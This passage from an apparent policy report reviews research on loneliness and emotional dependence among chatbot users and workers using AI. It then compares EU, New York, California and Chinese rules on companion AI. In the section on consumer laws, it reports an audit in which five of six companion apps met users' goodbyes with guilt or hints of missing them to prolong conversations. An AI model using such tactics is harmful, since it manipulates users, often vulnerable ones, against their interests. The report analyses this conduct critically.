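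The comparison group also matters. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) reports a trial in which 296 new students spent two weeks either texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting another student reduced loneliness. The chatbot did no better than the journal, so it was a poor substitute for a person even if it did no harm.

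Studies that follow people for longer tend to find worse outcomes, but with weaker evidence about cause. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters and other invented personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged had lower well-being, which the researchers attributed mainly to spending less time with other people in person. But engagement, time with others and well-being were all measured in the same follow-up survey, so some people might have become depressed and withdrawn from friends before turning to the chatbot. Heavy engagement at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI.

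*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long study in four English-speaking countries. The study suggests that loneliness led people to chatbots, and that using them for companionship may then have made the loneliness worse. This would explain why simple surveys consistently link chatbot use to loneliness, and why they overstate how much of it chatbots cause.

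### What 0.15% of a billion users means

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of emotional dependence, such as an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. For a service with a billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people a week.

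The true number could be much lower or higher. OpenAI explains that any system that catches a useful share of rare cases will also flag some people wrongly. Suppose that only 500,000 of the billion users are attached in this way. If the system catches 80% of them, it finds 400,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.11% of everyone else, it adds 1.1 million more. The total is still 1.5 million, although most of those people are not attached in this way. The system could also miss people who are deeply attached but rarely mention it.

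A weekly figure also does not show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share could range from 0.15%, if the same people are affected every week, to 52 times that, or 7.8%, if entirely different people are affected each week. Two weeks of loneliness after a break-up and an attachment that lasts for years look the same in one week's data. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable with them.

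Even a perfect count would show only prevalence. The 1.5 million could be people whom ChatGPT drew away from their friends, or people who already had no friends and would otherwise have become attached to a television character. To estimate how many cases ChatGPT causes, researchers would need to know how many of these people would have been in a similar state without it. Kirk's figure of one extra case per 23 people is the right kind of evidence, because it comes from a randomised comparison. But researchers can't combine it with OpenAI's 0.15%, because the two figures measure very different degrees of attachment.

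### Loneliness among people who work with AI

The best-known workplace research is older than ChatGPT. *No Person Is an Island* (Tang, Koopman and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies with 794 people, carried out in 2021 and 2022. Among 166 engineers at a Taiwanese biomedical company, those who interacted more with AI systems felt lonelier a week later. Relatives who lived with the engineers reported that the lonelier ones slept worse and drank more alcohol.

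The researchers then told 120 property consultants in Indonesia either to use AI as much as possible for three days or not to use it at all. The AI group was lonelier, and lonelier people slept worse, but the link between loneliness and drinking was not significant. A similar experiment with 294 employees of a Malaysian technology company linked loneliness to both sleep and drinking, although in this one the employees reported their own sleep and drinking. In the remaining study, 214 Americans advised an imaginary lemonade stand and said how they expected to sleep and drink that evening, which is weak evidence of how they actually slept and drank.

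Working with AI also made people feel a stronger need for company, and those who felt it more were more helpful to their colleagues. The increase in loneliness was larger among people who tend to worry about being abandoned.

The effects are suspiciously large. In Indonesia, three days of AI use raised loneliness by 2.1 points, or about 1.2 standard deviations. That is twelve times the change Zhao and colleagues saw when they took AI away for two weeks. Both groups knew what they had been told to do, which may have influenced their answers. The AI group reported about as much contact with coworkers as the other group, so a lack of contact doesn't explain the result. Tang and colleagues think people expect social signals from an AI system that behaves like a colleague, and feel deprived when none come. But the consultants they studied used software to match customers with properties and estimate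 prices. A modern chatbot gives many more social signals, which might make people less lonely or more attached to it.

Zhao and colleagues have since found some support for the direction of the effect among people who use modern AI mostly for practical tasks. Their estimate is much smaller and more believable, though they did not study colleagues in one workplace. Langer and Kluge list the loss of social ties among the main sources of strain when firms introduce AI. They also point out that depending less on colleagues and managers can be a relief, even if it weakens cohesion in the long run. None of this research shows how many office workers become emotionally dependent on an AI assistant.

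### Assessing isolation instead of attachment

Workplace law offers a way to act on this harm without diagnosing dependence, because isolation is already a recognised psychosocial hazard. Safe Work Australia's model code of practice lists remote or isolated work and poor support as hazards. The German authorities' joint guidance covers social relations at work, including too little contact with others and lack of support from colleagues.

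An assessor at the insurance office could look for dependence without asking whether anyone loves the assistant. She could check whether handlers now turn to it instead of their colleagues, whether the quota leaves time to talk about difficult claims, and whether anyone experienced is still available to ask. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) is about dependence that arises from routine use of AI, so these questions might reveal a problem before anyone thinks of the assistant as a friend.

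They would also suggest measures that don't depend on settling the science. The office could discuss difficult claims as a group once a week, or send certain claims to a named colleague instead of the assistant. This would take some working time, but it might catch overlooked exclusions. A ban on the assistant would be much harder to defend, given an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. Zhao's participants did not work significantly longer hours without AI, though this doesn't show that they got as much done.

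The route has limits. "Isolated work" in the Australian code mainly means working with few or no other people around, so a handler who sits among forty colleagues but talks to none of them fits better under poor support. Loneliness is also not an illness, so it matters here only as a possible cause of one. If the handler's colleagues are friendly and available but she prefers the assistant, her work may not be isolating. An employer that questioned her about her private conversations to find out why she prefers it would create another problem.

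### What consumer laws require

Consumer laws regulate the product rather than the workplace. They differ sharply in how much proof of harm they require before a company must act.

| Rule | Status | When it applies | Proof of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Has applied since February 2025 | An AI system manipulates or deceives people and distorts their decisions | Significant harm must have occurred or be reasonably likely |
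| New York's law on AI companions | In force since November 2025 | A company offers an AI companion | None |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A company offers a companion chatbot | None for most duties, but an injury for a private lawsuit |
| China's measures on human-like AI services | Draft published in December 2025 | A company offers the public a human-like AI for emotional interaction | None |

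The EU rule is a ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Proving a breach requires showing that the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and that these are intended to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

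The European Commission's non-binding guidelines, published in February 2025, interpret harm fairly broadly. Harm can be psychological and can build up over time. Whether it is significant depends on factors such as how severe, lasting and reversible it is, and how vulnerable the affected people are. The guidelines give the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which can lead to suicidal behaviour.

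Existing research meets only parts of this test. Kirk's trial shows that a design choice increases attachment, but it found no harm to health. The French trial found harm on average, but a chatbot that answers when someone talks to it isn't necessarily manipulating them. The clearest evidence of manipulation is an audit that *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes. When users said goodbye, five of six major companion apps responded with tactics such as guilt or hints of what they would miss, and these tactics kept people talking longer. To use this evidence under Article 5, an authority would still have to show that the extra conversation was reasonably likely to do significant harm. It would probably need internal company documents or the records of users who had come to harm.

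New York and California avoid this difficulty by imposing duties on everyone who offers a certain kind of product. New York requires companies to have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Companies must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

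California also requires companies to have a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and to notify users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might mistake it for one. At least every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must also file annual reports with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention that include how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports should provide some of the evidence that lawmakers lacked when they passed the law.

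China's draft comes closest to regulating dependence itself. It would forbid companies from designing products to replace social contact or create dependence. Companies would have to assess how dependent users are, step in when someone shows signs of addiction, and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. The authorities would not have to prove harm, but companies would have to recognise dependence, which OpenAI's experience suggests is hard. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's responses to sensitive conversations were acceptable, including conversations about emotional reliance, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. To comply, companies would also have to analyse users' feelings closely, even though the rules are meant to protect users from manipulation.

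### Can a few deaths justify a law?

In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October and later spoke in support of California's bill. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April sued OpenAI. Parents described both deaths to a US Senate committee the following month, shortly before California's governor signed the bill. More lawsuits followed, and OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* says a court has coordinated some of them into a single proceeding in California.

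The American laws reflect these cases. Both states require companies to have a plan for users at risk of suicide, and California gives minors extra protection. Neither requires companies to reduce loneliness, the outcome most of the trials measured. The EU's ban has a different origin. The Commission proposed a version of it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to address manipulation in general.

A few deaths can't show how often chatbots cause harm, or even whether they caused it in these cases. Among a billion users, many people will be in crisis whatever the chatbot does. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would again be 1.5 million people per billion. Legislators don't hold hearings about users who felt better after talking to a chatbot. If they hear only about the deaths, they may restrict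 conversations that help people, which is the kind of selective attention Sunstein warned about.

But trials are bad at detecting rare, severe harm. If 0.15% of people form a severe attachment, Fang's trial would have included one or two of them, and Kirk's about three. The roughly 6,200 French adults asked to talk to AI would have included about nine, and an average over thousands of people could not reveal what happened to those nine. Kirk's team also monitored participants' welfare throughout, so its trial can't show what happens to a vulnerable person whom nobody is monitoring.

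Individual cases also provide evidence that a trial average can't, because the record of a conversation shows what the chatbot said to someone who mentioned suicide. If it gave a dangerous answer, the company has a reason to fix that, whether or not the answer changed what the person did. OpenAI says a 2025 model update reduced undesirable responses by about 65% in conversations about self-harm and about 80% in conversations about emotional reliance. OpenAI measured this itself, using its own definitions, but the results suggest that the problem is partly due to how the chatbot is designed.

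Individual cases are therefore a reasonable basis for some duties but not for others. A suicide protocol needs evidence that people in crisis talk to chatbots, and OpenAI's figures show that they do. It doesn't need proof that the chatbot caused the crisis, just as a school needs a plan for distressed pupils even if it didn't cause their distress. The protocol is also a small burden compared with the life it might save, so a precautionary approach would support it even if it rarely worked. A limit on emotional conversations, or a duty to prevent dependence, would affect far more people, including those the conversations help, so it would need evidence about typical users, which is still mixed.

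The reminders are harder to defend. In Fang's trial, the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so a reminder after three hours would reach only people with much heavier use. A notice that the chatbot isn't human may not do much to reduce attachment either. Participants in Kirk's trial knew they were talking to AI, and on average saw it as more of a tool than a friend, but the warmer versions still increased their attachment. The notices cost almost nothing to add, which is a fair reason to keep them, but companies and legislators shouldn't count on them to prevent dependence.

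Neither New York's law nor California's does much for someone who becomes attached to an assistant at work. New York excludes systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity, and California's exclusions include chatbots used only for a business's operational purposes. A claims handler who confides in the assistant every day could argue that it is no longer "only" a business tool, but the insurer would answer that it bought the assistant to draft letters and summarise policies.
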